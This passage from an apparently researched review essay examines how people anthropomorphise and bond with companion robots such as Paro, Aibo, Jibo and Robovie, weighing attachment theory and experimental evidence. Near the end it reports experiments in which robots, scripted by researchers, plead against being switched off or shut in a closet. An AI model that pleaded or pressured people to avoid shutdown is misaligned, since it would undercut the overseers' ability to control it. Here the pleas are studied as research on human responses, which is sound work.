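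A test with Paro comes closer to isolating responsiveness. Takayanagi, Kirita and Shibata (2014), in *Comparison of Verbal and Emotional Responses of Elderly People with Mild/Moderate Dementia*, compared the robot with a stuffed toy lion at a Japanese care home. They analysed videos of 30 residents, 19 with mild or moderate dementia and 11 with severe dementia. The same member of staff brought each resident the robot in one session and the lion in another. Two raters watched six minutes of each video and noted, for every ten seconds, whether the resident talked, laughed, smiled or touched the robot or toy.

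Residents in both groups talked more to Paro than to the lion. The difference was statistically significant, and of the 30 residents, 22 talked more to Paro and none talked more to the lion. They also smiled and laughed more with the robot. But those with milder dementia touched and stroked the lion more. Takayanagi and colleagues suggest that they were trying to get a reaction out of it. If so, touch is a poor measure of how much someone likes a robot, because people may touch a toy more when it does nothing.

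Paro also differed from the lion in more than its responses. It was a different animal, and the researchers say that the residents with milder dementia didn't find the lion cute. A switched-off Paro would have been a fairer comparison. The member of staff also started conversations more often with the milder group when the lion was there, which left those residents less time to talk to the toy. The researchers did not balance the order in which residents met the robot and the lion. They argue that this doesn't matter because the residents had almost no short-term memory, but the sessions were three to six months apart, long enough for a resident's health or mood to change. Takanori Shibata, who invented Paro, was one of the three authors, supplied two robots free of charge and directed how staff used them. Despite these problems, a robot that moves and squeals probably does get more conversation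 than a toy that doesn't, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

*The psychosocial effects of a companion robot* (Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues, 2013) also reports a trial of Paro, at a care home in Auckland. The researchers randomly assigned 40 residents either to hour-long group sessions with Paro, twice a week for 12 weeks, or to the home's normal activities. Loneliness fell among those who spent time with the robot, compared with the others. Residents also talked to and touched the robot more than they did the home's resident dog, but this comparison was not randomised. They met Paro in sessions devoted to it, whereas the researchers observed the dog during general activities, when residents may have had other things to attend to, so the difference does not establish that they preferred the robot.

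The fall in loneliness doesn't show that the residents saw a mind in Paro, either. More of them joined in conversations about the robot than about the dog, so some of the company may have come from the other residents. The effect is also uncertain. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* combined only two small trials, this one and one that used Aibo, so its evidence is weak. Both trials had found a significant fall in loneliness, but the pooled estimate was a fall of 0.51 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 1.24 to a rise of 0.22. In the Aibo trial, visits from the robot reduced loneliness about as much as visits from a real dog. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* (2026) lists three more recent studies of pet robots, all with encouraging results, including one that used a robot parrot that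 hatched from an egg and grew up.

### Knowledge, unpredictability and the wish for company

People respond very differently to the same robot, and cues in the robot can't explain why. The most influential account of these differences, *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007), proposes three factors, one about what people know and two about what they want.

People know far more about being human than about being anything else, and they know it first-hand. This knowledge is usually the first to come to mind when something puzzling happens. A pair of eyes or a voice brings it to mind more readily, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an account of Epley's work. People who know a lot about how a robot or animal works can draw on that knowledge instead, so they should anthropomorphise it less. Epley and colleagues also expect anthropomorphism to vary with age and culture,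 since both affect what people know.

The second factor is the wish to understand and predict what a thing will do, which psychologists call effectance motivation. A driver who decides that her car "hates" cold mornings has a rule of thumb for when it won't start. On this view, people should anthropomorphise things most when those things are hard to predict or control. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) reported such an effect in *Making sense by making sentient*. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, found the same pattern among 885 Americans, who anthropomorphised gadgets more when they thought them less controllable. This correlation doesn't show which came first. People may think a gadget is hard to control because they already see it as having a will of its own.

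Epley also points to a brain-imaging study in which considering objects activated brain regions that people use to infer other people's mental states. Chicago Booth quotes him saying that seeing a mind in a thing "may not be mere metaphor". The result suggests that people draw on their ordinary ways of thinking about minds. It doesn't show that they believed the objects had minds, because people presumably use the same regions when they read a novel.

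The second factor applies well to pet robots. A robot that always did the same thing would soon seem mechanical, and one that behaved at random would be useless as company. Aibo and Moflin fall between the two because their behaviour changes as people handle them. An owner who wants to know why the robot ignored her this morning may find "it's sulking" a more satisfying explanation than anything in the manual.

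The third factor is the wish for company. People who lack human company may create some by treating an animal or gadget as humanlike. Epley, Akalis and colleagues (2008) tested this idea in three experiments on gadgets, pets and supernatural beings such as God, reported in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction*. Some participants were already lonely, and the researchers induced others to feel lonely. In both cases, loneliness went with more anthropomorphism or more belief in supernatural beings.

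Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci (2016), in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, again found a link between loneliness and anthropomorphism, this time in 178 people. Lonelier people were more inclined to say that gadgets, such as an alarm clock that rolls away from the sleeper, had free will. Reminding people of a close, supportive relationship made them anthropomorphise less. This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers varied the reminder and the attributions changed with it. According to Guingrich and Graziano, attachment anxiety, a tendency to worry that the people one is close to will leave, predicted anthropomorphism in the same study better than loneliness did.

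The largest replication, however, found weak or no evidence that lonely people anthropomorphise more, whether the questions were about gadgets, pets or supernatural beings. Xiao and colleagues followed the original set-up with 885 participants, and outside reviewers assessed their plan in advance. Their sample was about five times the size of Bartz's, so their result deserves more weight. But in *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter #750*, they warn that many answers were at the bottom of the scale and that measures meant to capture the same thing were only weakly related. If hardly anyone will say that an alarm clock has intentions, a questionnaire can't show whether lonely people say it more. The replication also looked only at people's usual level of loneliness and did not test whether making someone feel lonely has an effect.

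Loneliness is not quite the same as wanting company, since people who have been lonely for years may distrust others and stop seeking them out. In their 2025 study of the companion chatbot Replika, Guingrich and Graziano measured the two separately before participants began chatting. They measured the wish to connect by asking how far people agreed with statements such as "I want or need company right now". Loneliness on the first day had almost no correlation with how much people anthropomorphised the chatbot over the next three weeks (0.03), but the wish to connect was correlated with it (0.40). Among participants randomly assigned to play word games instead, the wish to connect had no significant correlation with anthropomorphism of the games (0.07). The wish to connect apparently matters more when the thing can serve as company.

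Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned people to chat or to play word games, but couldn't assign them to want company, so this isn't a causal result. Only 78 people completed the chatbot part, and those who already thought well of AI also anthropomorphised the chatbot more. Chatting also seems to have affected how much people wanted company. After one and two weeks, the chatbot users wanted it more than the word-game players did, though the difference had gone by the end. The wish for company is still the most promising of the explanations based on need, but a program that writes "I missed you" is very different from a furry robot that squeaks, so the finding may not apply to pet robots.

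### Social habits without belief

Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves offered a simpler explanation for much of this behaviour. People spend their lives dealing with other people, and they apply the same habits to anything that gives off similar signals. They may be polite to a computer without wondering whether it has feelings. Nass and Reeves claimed that "*all* people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media". They thought the habit was very old, because until recently only humans talked or gave praise. Researchers call this idea "computers are social actors", or CASA.

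Their best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. Students usually judge a lesson more kindly when the teacher asks them about it than when someone else does. In the experiment, a computer taught students some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Half the students then rated it on that same computer, and half on an identical one in another room. With ten people in each group, the average score was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. The students were evidently being polite to the computer, although when the researchers asked, people who behaved this way denied that computers called for such treatment.

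Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and found no difference between the groups, which both averaged 5.7. Heyselaar concludes that people treat machines socially only while they are new, and that the effect for today's robots and chatbots may fade within a generation. Heyselaar also suggests that people may now assume all computers share data, which would have made both groups polite. The scores fit this explanation at least as well, since both groups rated the computer about as highly as the polite group had in 1994. But that comparison is rough because the two experiments were thirty years apart and at different universities.

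Other attempts to find the effect have had mixed results. Heyselaar sorts them by how new the technology was. The effect appeared with a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not with a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. This sorting seems partly like hindsight, because it is hard to see why robots were new in 2016 but familiar five years later. Most researchers still apply the theory to newer machines. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) says its core is still valid, except possibly for desktop computers, and *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) says it should hold for chatbots because they are still new. Neither position tests the novelty explanation, which predicts that owners will talk to a pet robot less socially as the months pass.

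The two accounts are hard to separate because they predict much of the same behaviour. Xu, Chen and Huang (2022) review attempts to do so in *Deep mind in social responses to technologies*. In *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?*, Lee (2010) reasoned that if people respond socially because they take a computer to be humanlike, flattery from a more humanlike computer should work better, but it didn't. If they respond out of habit, flattery should work better on people too busy to think, but the busy participants became more suspicious. Kim and Sundar (2012), in *Anthropomorphism of computers*, proposed that people may anthropomorphise without thinking. Their participants denied treating a website as humanlike but still gave it personal qualities. People who laugh at a robot's greeting, however, have evidently noticed that something is odd.

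Xu and colleagues then studied what 834 people responded to in technologies without asking them directly. They used a statistical technique that turns judgments of how technologies differ into a map, with similar ones close together. The maps fitted the habit account better. This supports Nass and Reeves, but only for trust and the sense of being with someone, neither of which requires believing that the machine feels.

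Irony allows a more specific test, because a listener has to work out what the speaker meant, and politeness doesn't help with that. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) used brain responses to study how people understand ironic remarks they think come from an AI. As the title indicates, people seem to see intention behind an AI's words only to some extent. The paper also raises the possibility that people who are polite to a machine are treating it as an extension of its programmer, an explanation both accounts tend to leave out.

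For pet robots, the most useful experiment would test whether changing owners' beliefs also changes their behaviour. Researchers could show half of a group of owners exactly how the robot produces its responses, then record how all of them talk and hum to it and ask what they think it feels. If owners hum because they believe the robot has feelings, those who have seen the explanation should attribute less feeling to it and hum to it less. If they hum out of habit, they might attribute less feeling to it but hum just as much. Their humming might also stay the same because they had been humming for themselves all along, so the researchers would need to record the same people when the robot is in another room.

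## Is the bond with a pet or a pet robot really attachment?

When people say they are attached to a pet or a robot, they mean that they are fond of it and would be sorry to lose it, and there is no reason to doubt them. Psychologists use the word more narrowly, so that a person can love a dog, sing to it every night and grieve for years after it dies without ever having been attached to it. The narrower sense is useful because it leads to predictions about what people do when they are frightened, ill or exhausted, which researchers can test without first settling what the dog or the robot feels.

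### Bowlby's theory and Ainsworth's criteria

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby set out attachment theory in *Attachment and Loss* (1969). He thought that young children have a system that tracks how available a protective adult is. If the adult seems too far away, or something alarming happens, the child cries, calls or crawls towards the adult until it feels safe. Pain, hunger, tiredness and unfamiliar places can also set the system off. Bowlby first thought the system's goal was physical closeness, and later that it was the child's sense that the adult was available. Most psychologists now describe the goal as felt security, according to Khan and Blagrove (2026) in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*.

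A toddler in a park shows both sides of the attachment system. When it falls over, it runs to its father for comfort, using him as what psychologists call a safe haven. When all is well, it uses him as a secure base, wandering off to look at the ducks and glancing back now and then to check he is still there.

Mary Ainsworth, who worked with Bowlby, asked how attachment differs from other close ties. In *Attachments Beyond Infancy* (1989), she set out five marks of what she called an affectional bond:

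- It lasts.
- It is with a particular individual whom nobody else can replace.
- It matters emotionally.
- The person wants to stay close to that individual.
- The person feels distress when something separates them against their will.

An affectional bond is an attachment only if the person also seeks security and comfort from the other individual and can use them as a base for exploring. Two friends who have had lunch every week for thirty years may meet all the criteria for an affectional bond, but if neither turns to the other in trouble, they are not attached in this sense, though their friendship may still be deep.

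### Why a lullaby is evidence of caregiving

*Would the Dog Be a Person's Child or Best Friend?* (Savalli and Mariti, 2020) describes a separate caregiving system in adults. It switches on when an adult notices danger or hears the child cry, and switches off once physical contact has settled the child. Ainsworth traced parents' bonds with their children to this system. A baby is therefore attached to its mother, but the mother is normally not attached to the baby, however much she loves it. Psychologists have studied the caregiving system less than the child's attachment. Bowlby himself concentrated almost entirely on the child's side, according to *The complexity of the caregiving system*.

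Singing a lullaby is a form of caregiving, because the singer treats the listener as the one who is tired or upset and needs settling. A woman who hums to her dog at bedtime, or a man who hums to his robot, is acting like the parent in Bowlby's theory. The humming doesn't show that either of them is attached to the listener. To find out whether the man is attached to the robot, we would need to know whether he picks it up after bad news or wants it beside him when he has a fever.

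People may also hum to a pet to calm themselves. A woman who can't sleep, for example, might fetch her dog and hum into its fur for her own comfort. A recording of the tune wouldn't show whom she was comforting, but a record of what happened just before might, such as whether the dog had whimpered or she had been lying awake. The roles can also change from one night to the next. *The Complexity of the Human–Animal Bond* describes people and their pets as taking turns giving and needing care.

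### Dogs in the Strange Situation

If owners are caregivers, their dogs should be attached to them. Researchers have tested this with the Strange Situation, a procedure Ainsworth designed for one-year-olds. A mother and child enter an unfamiliar room, a stranger joins them, and the mother leaves and comes back twice. A securely attached child explores while the mother is there, goes to her when she returns, and then goes back to playing.

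In *Attachment behavior in dogs (Canis familiaris)* (1998), Topál, Miklósi and colleagues tested 51 dogs and their owners with an adapted version of the procedure. After separations, the dogs approached their owners and sought contact with them more than with the stranger. They also played and explored more when the owner was in the room, as Solomon, Beetz and colleagues report in *Attachment security in companion dogs* (2018). The dogs varied a great deal, but Topál's team found no effect of breed, age, sex or living conditions on most measures.

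The order of events makes such results ambiguous, because the owner is always there at the start, when the room is new. A dog might explore more at first because there is more to sniff, and less later because it has lost interest, which would look like an effect of the owner's presence. In *Is the dog-human relationship an attachment bond?* (2003), Prato-Previde and colleagues found that dogs scratched at the door after their owner left, stared at the owner's empty chair and spent longer with the owner's clothes than with the stranger's. But they thought the fixed order prevented them from concluding that the bond was attachment. Palmer and Custance (2008) then varied the order and found that owners did serve as a secure base. Solomon and colleagues say that studies with other changes to the procedure have mostly supported the same conclusion.

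It is less certain that dogs form lasting attachments to one particular person. In *Attachment Behavior of Adult Dogs (Canis familiaris) Living at Rescue Centers*, Gácsi, Topál and colleagues (2001) tested 60 shelter dogs. A handler spent three ten-minute sessions with each of 40 dogs, then took the owner's role in the test. When the handler returned to the room, these dogs sought more contact than the other 20 did with a person they had never met. Half an hour is a very short time to form a bond with someone irreplaceable, and Solomon and colleagues cite the result as a reason for doubt. But shelter dogs may be unusually eager for human company, and the experiment doesn't show that a dog would replace an owner of ten years as quickly.

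A dog might also prefer its owner to a stranger simply because it knows the owner better. *Can you read my poker-face?*, a study of how dogs react when a person's face goes blank, leaves open whether attachment or familiarity explains how the dogs behaved with their owners. Testing whether people give dogs a sense of security can help distinguish the two. In one experiment that Khan and Blagrove describe, a stranger approached dogs in a threatening way, and the dogs' hearts reacted less when their owner was with them. In another, Cimarelli and colleagues (2021) gave dogs a problem to solve and found that strangers did not provide security for former shelter dogs or other family dogs.

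Solomon and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that the Strange Situation measures something about the relationship. They adapted Ainsworth's classification of children for 59 dogs and rated 61 per cent as secure, about the same share as among toddlers. They separately watched how owners behaved when a stranger mildly threatened the dog. Owners of secure dogs were more sensitive to the dog's distress, as researchers also find with mothers and babies. Less excitable dogs were more often secure, so temperament may explain part of the pattern. It is still reasonable to say that many dogs are attached to their owners, though there is some doubt about how exclusive and lasting the attachment is.

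### Do owners seek security from their pets?

The Strange Situation shows how dogs treat their owners, but most of the evidence on whether owners are attached to their dogs comes from questionnaires. According to *Influence of Owners' Attachment Style and Personality*, owners turn to their dogs to relieve stress more than to relatives or friends, though not more than to romantic partners. The same paper cites a study in which owners, mostly of dogs and cats, saw their pets as more like their own child than like any other member of the family. Savalli and Mariti think both findings are right, even though adults don't usually turn to their children for protection. On their view, the bond combines the one between child and caregiver with friendship between adults, in which each friend can comfort the other.

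There is also some evidence for the secure base. Savalli and Mariti cite a study in which owners were more confident about their goals and how to reach them when their dog was close by. Khan and Blagrove cite experiments in which a dog's company reduced bodily signs of stress in children and adults. But questionnaires record only what owners say they do, and being calmer near a dog is different from going to it when something is wrong. Many studies of "pet attachment" don't try to separate the two. *Exploring the connection between pet attachment and owner mental health* (2025) mentions a review of 40 studies of attachment and depression, of which only seven fitted the psychological theory of attachment. Many other studies in the field measure only how strong the bond is.

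The best-known biological evidence about the bond is a study by Miho Nagasawa and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2015. The researchers measured oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth, breastfeeding and social bonds, in the urine of dogs and their owners before and after they spent half an hour together. When dogs gazed at their owners for a long time, levels rose in both. Hand-raised wolves rarely gazed at their handlers, and those pairs showed no rise. In a second experiment, the researchers sprayed oxytocin into dogs' noses. Female dogs then looked at their owners for longer, and those owners' oxytocin rose. The researchers proposed that gazing and oxytocin reinforce each other, as they may between mothers and babies, and that dogs acquired this feedback loop during domestication.

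There are several reasons for caution. The spray did not make male dogs gaze for longer, though we would expect it to if the loop were general to dogs and people. Pet dogs and hand-raised wolves live very different lives, so domestication need not explain the difference between them, and among wolves a long stare can be a threat. Oxytocin in urine is also only an indirect sign of what is happening in the brain. Even if the loop is real, it doesn't show which role the owner is playing, because oxytocin is involved in looking after a baby. The rise in owners' oxytocin may be a sign of caregiving, in which case it fits the lullaby better than it fits attachment.

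### Four questions to ask about a robot

Researchers who study robots have often used the word "attachment" without applying the tests that go with it. Khan and Blagrove therefore propose four questions about the tie between a particular person and a particular robot.

Researchers first ask whether the owner has a tie to the robot at all. The tie must have outlasted the first few weeks, when much of the interest in a new robot is due to novelty. The owner must also seek the robot's company for its own sake, say that the robot matters to them, and have shown distress at a real interruption, such as a breakdown. Researchers can establish all of this by watching and interviewing owners, without an experiment.

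Khan and Blagrove next ask whether the person prefers this robot to another of the same kind. An owner might have to choose between her own Moflin and an identical one. Researchers could also copy her robot's memory into the duplicate, which nobody can do with animals. Khan and Blagrove would expect an owner with a selective bond to want the original even then. This is a strict standard, since an owner who happily took the duplicate might say she had kept the same companion in a new body.

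The third question is how the robot affects the person's body, since it might lower stress hormones, steady the heart or dull pain. Khan and Blagrove include this question because a robot can easily seem like a special friend by using someone's name and recalling past conversations, but they think designers can't fake a bodily response that depends on one particular robot. They define an affective social bond as a lasting preference for a partner who has such effects.

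The last question is whether the person seeks security from the robot, which is Ainsworth's deciding criterion for attachment. To answer it, researchers have to put people under mild stress, vary whether their own robot is available and see whether they go to it. A robot that lowers someone's heart rate isn't serving as a safe haven if the person never turns to it.

The answers lead to one of six verdicts:

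| Verdict | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|
| Attachment | A tie, a preference for this robot, and security-seeking |
| Affective social bond | A tie, a preference for this robot, and an effect on the body |
| Affiliative preference | A tie and a preference for this robot |
| Affectional tie | A tie only |
| Non-specific regulation | An effect on the body that any similar robot might have |
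| No relationship to classify | No tie, often because the encounter was too short |

Khan and Blagrove applied the procedure to a selection of 16 entries from published work on robots and companion programs. They classified none as an attachment or an affective social bond. Seven showed no relationship to classify, though most of these had used the word "bond" or "bonding". One of the seven was based on a single question to people who had listened to two short speeches by a robot. Of the rest, they classified five as affectional ties, three as non-specific regulation and one, about owners of the original Aibo, as an affiliative preference. The best evidence of lasting ties came from studies that took no bodily measurements, and the studies with the best measurements had not shown that ties lasted.

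This doesn't show that nobody is attached to a robot. Most of the researchers had not run the relevant tests, and Khan and Blagrove distinguish "not tested" from "tested and not met". They also did not select the studies systematically, and they admit that they applied their own standards loosely. In one study, 18 of 19 families still had the same robot four years after a six-month trial. Khan and Blagrove call this an affectional tie, although the families had not been separated from their robots, so nobody could have observed distress at separation. Yet they don't classify the bond in a five-month study of toddlers and a robot the same way, partly because that study had not assessed such distress. A stricter reading would not change the broad result, because it would only move more studies down the table.

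The closest thing to evidence of security-seeking comes from Nozawa and colleagues (2026), who lent robots to families for a week and then had mothers leave their children for a while at home. Children touched the robot more during the separation, as they might if it were a safe haven, but many children do the same with a blanket or a teddy bear. The researchers compared children with and without a robot and never offered a second, identical one, so the experiment doesn't show that it mattered whether the robot was the child's own.

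The physiological evidence has similar gaps. Khan and Blagrove cite a study by Imamura and colleagues (2023) in which owners of companion robots had more oxytocin than people without one. Living with a robot may raise oxytocin, or people who already have more of it may be more likely to buy a robot. In the same study, touching a robot lowered the stress hormone cortisol in both owners and non-owners, which suggests that a robot can calm people who have no history with it.

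### The case for calling it weak attachment

Rabb, Law and colleagues, in *An Attachment Framework for Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), prefer to place relationships on a scale from weak to strong attachment, based on four features: using the other as a secure base, using it as a safe haven, seeking closeness and feeling distress at separation. The more of these features a relationship has, and the more pronounced they are, the stronger the attachment. They put relationships between people at the strong end, those with pets slightly lower, and those with gods and treasured objects lower still.

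Most robots make weak attachment figures because their makers design them for one job. A robot vacuum cleaner is always at home and meets a practical need, but it offers little comfort. Rabb and colleagues think that Paro comes closest to a pet, because it is soft and soothing and gets people talking to each other, but they found little sign that people in care homes felt distress when parted from it. They also argue that some well-known warnings about children becoming attached to robots are based on what a robot could do for someone, without enough evidence of what robots have actually done.

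Rabb and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes protect and teach robots, but they leave this out of their scale. They argue that people build robots to meet human needs, and that a robot's apparent helplessness only serves that purpose. Their scale can therefore measure whether a person finds comfort in a robot, but not whether the person cares for it, for example by singing it a lullaby.

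The main argument for using the word "attachment" loosely is practical. Mitchell and Jeon (2025), who reviewed 30 studies of attachment to robots, accept that the strict definition identifies the deepest relationships. But they worry that it would leave most people's ties with robots unstudied, because most of those ties are weak. Krueger and colleagues use an even looser sense, where bonding means roughly the amount of emotional interaction a person has with a robot.

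Khan and Blagrove agree that weak ties deserve study, but they want separate names for them because the parts of a relationship don't rise and fall together. Suppose a woman in a care home grows calmer whenever she has a Paro on her lap and doesn't mind which Paro it is, while an Aibo owner refuses any replacement but never turns to the robot for comfort. Both might score near the middle of a single scale, although their relationships with the robots have almost nothing in common. This is a good objection to a single score, but it has less force against the four features that Rabb and colleagues use, since researchers could report each one separately. In another paper from 2022, Law, Rabb and others concluded that the word "attachment" should be kept for relationships with all four.

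### Mourning for Aibo and Jibo

Journalists probably cite mourning more often than any other evidence that people become attached to robots. Sony stopped making the original Aibo in 2006 and stopped servicing it in 2014. Some owners paid an independent firm to keep theirs running. From 2015, a Buddhist temple in Chiba, near Tokyo, held funerals for Aibos whose parts would be used to repair others. Knox and Watanabe (2018) interviewed owners and a repair firm for a paper on these funerals.

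The Aibos clearly mattered to these owners, and the ties had lasted, since any original Aibo that needed repairs after 2014 was at least eight years old. It is harder to say whether the funerals show distress at separation. Japanese temples also hold services for dolls and worn-out sewing needles, so a ceremony may express gratitude or follow custom without much grief. Some owners had also chosen the separation by donating their robots for parts, and Ainsworth's criterion concerns separation that the person didn't choose. Interviews with owners could show how they felt, but not how often they had sought the robot's company while it still worked.

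Khan and Blagrove treat the repairs as evidence that owners wanted their own Aibo and no other, since they paid to fix it when they could have replaced it. This is suggestive, but Sony sold no new Aibo between 2014 and 2018, so the realistic alternative was a second-hand one of about the same age. Soldiers who work with bomb-disposal robots are a better example. In interviews that Khan and Blagrove cite, some soldiers turned down a replacement that worked just as well and asked for their own robot back.

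The evidence that Khan and Blagrove draw on doesn't show owners seeking security from Aibo when they were frightened or ill, and nobody measured the robot's effect on their bodies. The evidence supports a lasting preference for a particular robot, which is more than most research on robots has shown but falls short of attachment.

The case of Jibo is weaker. Jibo was a foot-tall talking home robot with a round screen for a face, and it depended on its maker's servers. The company laid off most of its staff and sold its assets in 2018, and in 2019 the robots announced that the servers would shut down. TRT World interviewed Christal White, a customer service director in Texas who had owned a Jibo for more than two years. It had begun to annoy her by interrupting her conference calls, and she and her husband were talking about moving it to an empty guest room. "My heart broke," she said of hearing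 about the shutdown, and she compared Jibo to an annoying dog that you realise you had loved all along.

White's tie with Jibo had lasted, and the news evidently upset her. But she had been planning to put the robot further away, which is the opposite of wanting to stay close to it. She was distressed by the announcement of a loss, whereas Khan and Blagrove require distress at an actual interruption. She couldn't have shown a preference for her own Jibo over another, because the shutdown affected them all, and she didn't describe going to it for comfort. By their criteria, her story doesn't establish even an affectional tie. It is also only one person's account in a news report, which may omit times when Jibo cheered her up.

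The loss may have revealed an attachment that White hadn't noticed, as people sometimes realize how much they relied on someone only after that person has gone. But it is at least as likely that she felt sorry for Jibo. The small robot had just told her family that it was about to stop working, and pity for something helpless is a caregiver's response. Parents grieve for children who never protected them, so grief for a robot, like a lullaby, may come from having looked after it.

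## Do people who care for a robot believe that it feels?

People can look after a robot for years, and mourn it when it breaks, while thinking of it as a machine. An owner who calls a robot "my baby" may not think it can feel pain, so comparing how people treat a robot with what they say about it helps only if they are asked specific questions.

### What Aibo's owners wrote

For *Hardware companions?* (2003), Friedman, Kahn and Hagman collected 6,438 messages that owners of the original Aibo had posted in online discussion forums, and sorted what they said about the robot. According to the summary in *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 75 per cent of the forum members spoke of Aibo as a piece of technology, 48 per cent as lifelike, 60 per cent as having mental states and 59 per cent as a social being. Only 12 per cent of postings gave it moral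 standing, for instance by saying that it had rights, deserved respect or could be blamed for what it did.

If 75 per cent of members wrote about technology and 60 per cent about mental states, at least 35 per cent must have done both. Knowing that Aibo was a machine evidently didn't stop many owners from writing about its mind. It is harder to tell what they meant, because wanting a ball and recognising a face are mental states, and people attribute abilities like these to robots fairly easily. One owner, who often told an Aibo named Spaz that they loved it, wrote that it was "more of a person to me". The remark shows how much Spaz mattered to the owner, but not whether the owner thought Spaz could feel.

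The low figure for moral standing suggests that most members didn't think Aibo could suffer. In the survey by Gray and colleagues, people least wanted to harm the characters they thought most capable of feeling. But the forum members were chatting, and nobody had asked them whether it was wrong to hurt an Aibo. They may have believed it was without saying so, just as people who write about their real dogs seldom mention that it is wrong to kick them.

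Owners' use of the off switch may be better evidence of what they believed. Donath (2018) reports in *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?* that many said they loved their Aibo but also liked being able to turn it off when they went on holiday. An owner who thought Aibo got lonely might have hesitated to do this, though an owner could also think that a robot feels things only while it is on. Donath is probably right that the owners knew their robots weren't living beings, but someone could know this and still think that a robot feels.

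### Children who played with Aibo

In *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues (2004) gave 80 children, aged from nearly three to just over six, an Aibo and a soft toy dog of about the same size, and interviewed them about each while they played with it. On average, about a quarter of the children said that Aibo was alive, and 66 per cent attributed mental states to it, such as being able to feel happy. They gave almost the same answers about the toy, with 64 per cent attributing mental states to it. Taken alone, these answers suggest that the children hardly distinguished between the two.

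Their behaviour was very different. The researchers counted how often the children did various things with each dog:

| Behaviour | With Aibo | With the toy dog |
|---|---|---|
| Showing affection, such as stroking or kissing | 294 | 310 |
| Trying to get it to respond | 683 | 180 |
| Flinching or being wary | 143 | 1 |
| Hitting, throwing or handling it roughly | 39 | 184 |
| Moving it or making sounds for it | 20 | 207 |

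Kahn and colleagues argue that the children can't have been pretending with Aibo in the way they pretended with a toy dog. To make the toy dog fetch, a child might hop it across the floor. With Aibo, a child might put a ball in front of it, tell it to kick, and then wait for it to respond. The researchers also think that the children flinched because they believed Aibo might be a threat. This is less convincing, because children also flinch at a jack-in-the-box. The children may also have thrown Aibo less often than the toy because it was hard and heavy.

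Affection is the behaviour in the table closest to singing a lullaby, and the only one that didn't differ significantly between the two dogs. The children stroked and kissed the motionless toy about as often as the robot, so affection alone would not have shown that they saw anything special in Aibo.

Older children distinguish more clearly between a robot and an animal, but not on every question. *What do children make of robot dogs?* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a study by Gail Melson and colleagues in which 72 children aged 7 to 15 spent 45 minutes with an Aibo and 45 with a live Australian shepherd. The children saw the real dog as more alive, and they prodded Aibo and picked it up as if it were an object. Yet they were no more likely to say it was okay to hit Aibo than to hit the dog.

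The children seem to have thought a blow would hurt Aibo, but there are other reasons not to hit a robot that cost more than a thousand dollars. Melson's team asked five moral questions, and on average 76 per cent of the answers favoured Aibo, against 86 per cent for the dog. Two of the questions were whether it would be all right to throw Aibo in the garbage or destroy it. Kahn and colleagues point out in their later paper that a child might say no to both about an expensive computer, because either would be a waste.

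### Shutting a robot away or switching it off

For that later paper, the researchers had children watch someone treat a robot badly and then questioned them in more detail. A hidden operator controlled the robot, a talking humanoid on wheels called Robovie. Ninety children, aged 9, 12 and 15, each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, looking at an aquarium and playing a guessing game. An experimenter then interrupted the game and said Robovie had to go into a closet. The operator had Robovie protest that this was unfair and that it was scared of the dark, but the experimenter put it in the closet anyway.

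When Robovie asked the children for a hug, 94 per cent hugged it. In the interview afterwards, 60 per cent said that it had feelings. At least 34 per cent therefore hugged it but did not say that it had feelings. An observer couldn't have told from the hugs which children thought Robovie could feel, because nearly all of them hugged it.

The children's answers about comforting Robovie show a similar gap. 81 per cent felt they would need to comfort it if it told them it was sad, but only 64 per cent said that it could be sad. Among the 15-year-olds, the figures were 67 and 46 per cent. Some of the children apparently felt that they should comfort a robot that said it was sad, whether or not that was true.

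Moral judgments seem to have followed belief more closely. Just over half of the children (54 per cent) said it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet. Nearly all said it would be wrong to do this to a person, and all said it would be fine to do it to a broom. The 15-year-olds were the least likely to object (37 per cent, compared with 57 per cent of the 9-year-olds and 70 per cent of the 12-year-olds), and also the least likely to say that Robovie had feelings. But eight of the 90 children thought Robovie deserved a good deal of moral protection, though they were fairly doubtful that it had a mind or could be a friend.

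These results probably overstate what children believe about pet robots. Robovie talked about its feelings in lines the researchers had written. Most of the children also didn't realise that a person at a computer was controlling it. When the interviewer mentioned that another child thought so, 81 per cent disagreed. Moflin only wriggles and squeaks, so a child has less reason to think it is scared of the dark.

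Adults can be reluctant to harm or switch off a robot too. Kate Darling, Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal (2015) asked people to hit a small insect-like robot with a mallet. People hesitated longer if the researchers had introduced the robot with a name and a life story, especially people who readily feel concern for others. The made-up story gave no evidence that the robot could feel. People may have hesitated for much the same reason they feel sorry for a character in a novel.

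In an experiment by Aike Horstmann and colleagues (2018), adults talked to a small humanoid robot and could then switch it off. The robot begged 43 of them not to, and 13 of those left it on. Everyone in the comparison group, whose robot didn't object, switched it off. Some who left it on said that the robot hadn't wanted to be switched off, or that they felt sorry for it. These explanations suggest they believed the robot had feelings, although people also give way to requests out of politeness. The other 30 switched the robot off despite its pleading, which would be cruel if they were convinced that it was frightened.

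### What adults say when asked

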